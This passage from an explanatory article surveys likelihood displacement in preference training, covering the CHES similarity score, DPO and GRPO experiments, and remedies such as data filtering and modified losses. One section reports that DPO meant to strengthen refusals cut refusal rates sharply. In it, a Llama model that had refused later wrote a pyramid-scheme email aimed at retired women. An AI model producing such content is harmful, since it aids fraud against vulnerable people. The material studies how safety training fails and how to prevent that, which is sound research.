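With longer responses, the rate also depends on inner products between hidden embeddings at different positions. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. To get a score that is easy to compute, Razin and colleagues dropped the unembedding terms and set every coefficient to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

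$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x, y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x, y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x, y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

If the embeddings of the preferred response add up to $(2,0)$ and those of the dispreferred response add up to $(2,1)$, the score is $4 - 4 = 0$. If those of the dispreferred response add up to $(-1,2)$ instead, the score is $-2 - 4 = -6$. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly and that more displacement is likely.

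Setting all the coefficients to one is a rough simplification that gets the sign wrong for a sizable minority, since on average only a little over 69 percent are positive. The theory also describes only the direction of change at a given moment. The score is computed for each pair in isolation, but a further theorem shows that training on other prompts can worsen displacement even when their preferences don't contradict the pair in question.

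The evidence for the score is therefore experimental. For each of OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the team ranked the preference pairs in the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm datasets by CHES score. They took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from lowest to highest, and trained the model on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the degree of displacement perfectly. Preferred responses became less likely after training on high-scoring pairs and more likely after training on low-scoring ones. The results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

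Two other measures of similarity failed this test: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings. For almost all subsets chosen by these measures, the preferred responses became more likely.

Pairs with a long dispreferred response tend to get high CHES scores, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products. The comparison did not include a ranking by length alone, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from length.

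### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. The training used roughly 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, so the data were on-policy. A judge model labeled the responses, refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. In over 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so they were similar in the way "No" and "Never" are.

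After one epoch, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Before training, Llama had twice refused a prompt asking for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, but afterwards it wrote the email.

Refusal rates fell just as they had on the full dataset when the team trained only on pairs of two refusals. The drop therefore didn't depend on the pairs of two harmful answers, which could have taught the models to comply. The usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop either, since the training aimed only at refusal. The learning rate may have made the drop larger, because the team chose the highest rate that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in the single-token experiments.

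They compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES score, which averages the embeddings over tokens instead of summing them. These were mostly pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. The second added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. The third trained on "gold" pairs, each with one refusal and one harmful answer written by various other models and labeled by people.

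| Training | Change in preferred log probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the SFT term |

Filtering prevented the harm, raising refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred responses still lost a lot of probability. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. This suggests that a fall in the preferred response's probability is not a reliable sign of harm on its own, and that developers need to check what the model now writes instead of that response.

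The filter worked only when it kept at most about 15 percent of the data. When it kept more, refusal rates dropped again. Keeping 5 percent of the 370 pairs leaves about 18, so filtering also cut the amount of training, and the paper reports no run on an equally small random subset. The gold runs used a lower learning rate than the others, which also weakens that comparison.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement always occurs. Developers have used DPO successfully to improve instruction following, so displacement must often be harmless there. Displacement is riskier where few answers are acceptable, and several groups had already found that DPO can hurt performance in mathematics. The refusal experiment used two small models from 2024, and the team did not settle whether CHES filtering helps in general instruction following.

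### Rival explanations

Pal and colleagues had shown in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. The 512-pair experiments don't refute that, but they show that edit distance is a poor predictor of displacement in ordinary preference data, where two responses can differ in most of their words and still have similar embeddings.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, propose a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. If training makes one token less likely while the hidden embedding stays fixed, the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely of them therefore gains most, and the probabilities of the rest often fall.

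Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot cause displacement in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland analyzed it, a linear model with one-token responses. There, the update toward the preferred token exactly cancels the squeezing, so training only raises the preferred token's score and lowers the dispreferred token's. The objection is sound for that setting, but in longer responses the model predicts most of the tokens after different prefixes and with different probabilities, so the two effects need not cancel. Squeezing and embedding similarity could both contribute to displacement.

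The choice of explanation affects which data to remove. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small. Razin advises preferring pairs that are clearly distinct, some of which may be easy negatives. His criterion concerns embeddings and the other concerns probabilities, so they aren't direct opposites, but a filter based on one could keep examples that the other would discard.

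### Changing the loss

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data, so it isn't only a side effect of fitting particular examples. Several groups have tried to prevent it by changing the loss function, which lets them keep all the training data. Pal and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was before training.

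*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which DPO derives with other penalties. Each uses a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The paper's theory suggests that a loss is more prone to displacement the further below 1 this function has its minimum. The minimum is at about 0.37 for DPO, where $f(t) = t \log t$, and at about 0.57 for χPO, an earlier alternative. The proposed SquaredDPO uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. This method targets the fall in probability itself, which the filtering experiment showed differs from the harm.

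### Displacement in reinforcement learning

GRPO trains on fresh samples from the policy, but it also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which can resemble right ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in GRPO. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and measured how a single GRPO update changed the probability of the right ones. That probability barely rose for many questions, and in one 1.5-billion-parameter model it fell for a significant share of them. They call both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement", a broader term than Razin's because it includes small increases.

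The affected questions often had wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, a response to a question about odd primes below 30 followed the correct steps but left out 29, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token of such a response equally, including the correct steps. Deng and colleagues extended Razin's theorem for longer responses to cover groups of answers and derived a score similar to CHES. For one model, the ten questions with the highest scores included six of the ten with the smallest likelihood change, while a random ranking would include about two.

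They criticize filtering because it wastes data, and instead reduce the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most lower the probability of right ones. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 41.9, though most of the difference comes from a gain equal to one problem on a small benchmark. Removing all penalties on wrong answers lowered the average to 39.8, so penalizing them is useful on the whole.

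*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also extends the analysis behind the squeezing effect to GRPO and gives a score meant to identify harmful tokens before an update. *ANCORA* (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on embeddings. GRPO concentrates its penalty on the few wrong answers it samples, when ideally it would spread the penalty over all wrong answers. The policy then learns to avoid those outputs instead of moving toward correct ones in general.

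The most serious reported consequence is that GRPO training often collapses in models that use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied why in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. In one run, the probability of correct responses declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training failed. By step 140, about 60 percent of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so GRPO was penalizing good searches. The researchers describe a spiral in which less likely responses produce larger harmful gradients, which make correct responses even less likely.

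Their remedy penalizes a fall in the likelihood of a search or answer, and applies the penalty only to the tokens responsible. It stabilized training and improved results on seven question-answering benchmarks over plain GRPO, by 45 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that falling likelihood contributes to the collapse, but weaker evidence that displacement starts it, because the penalty might also steady training if the fall were a symptom of some other instability.
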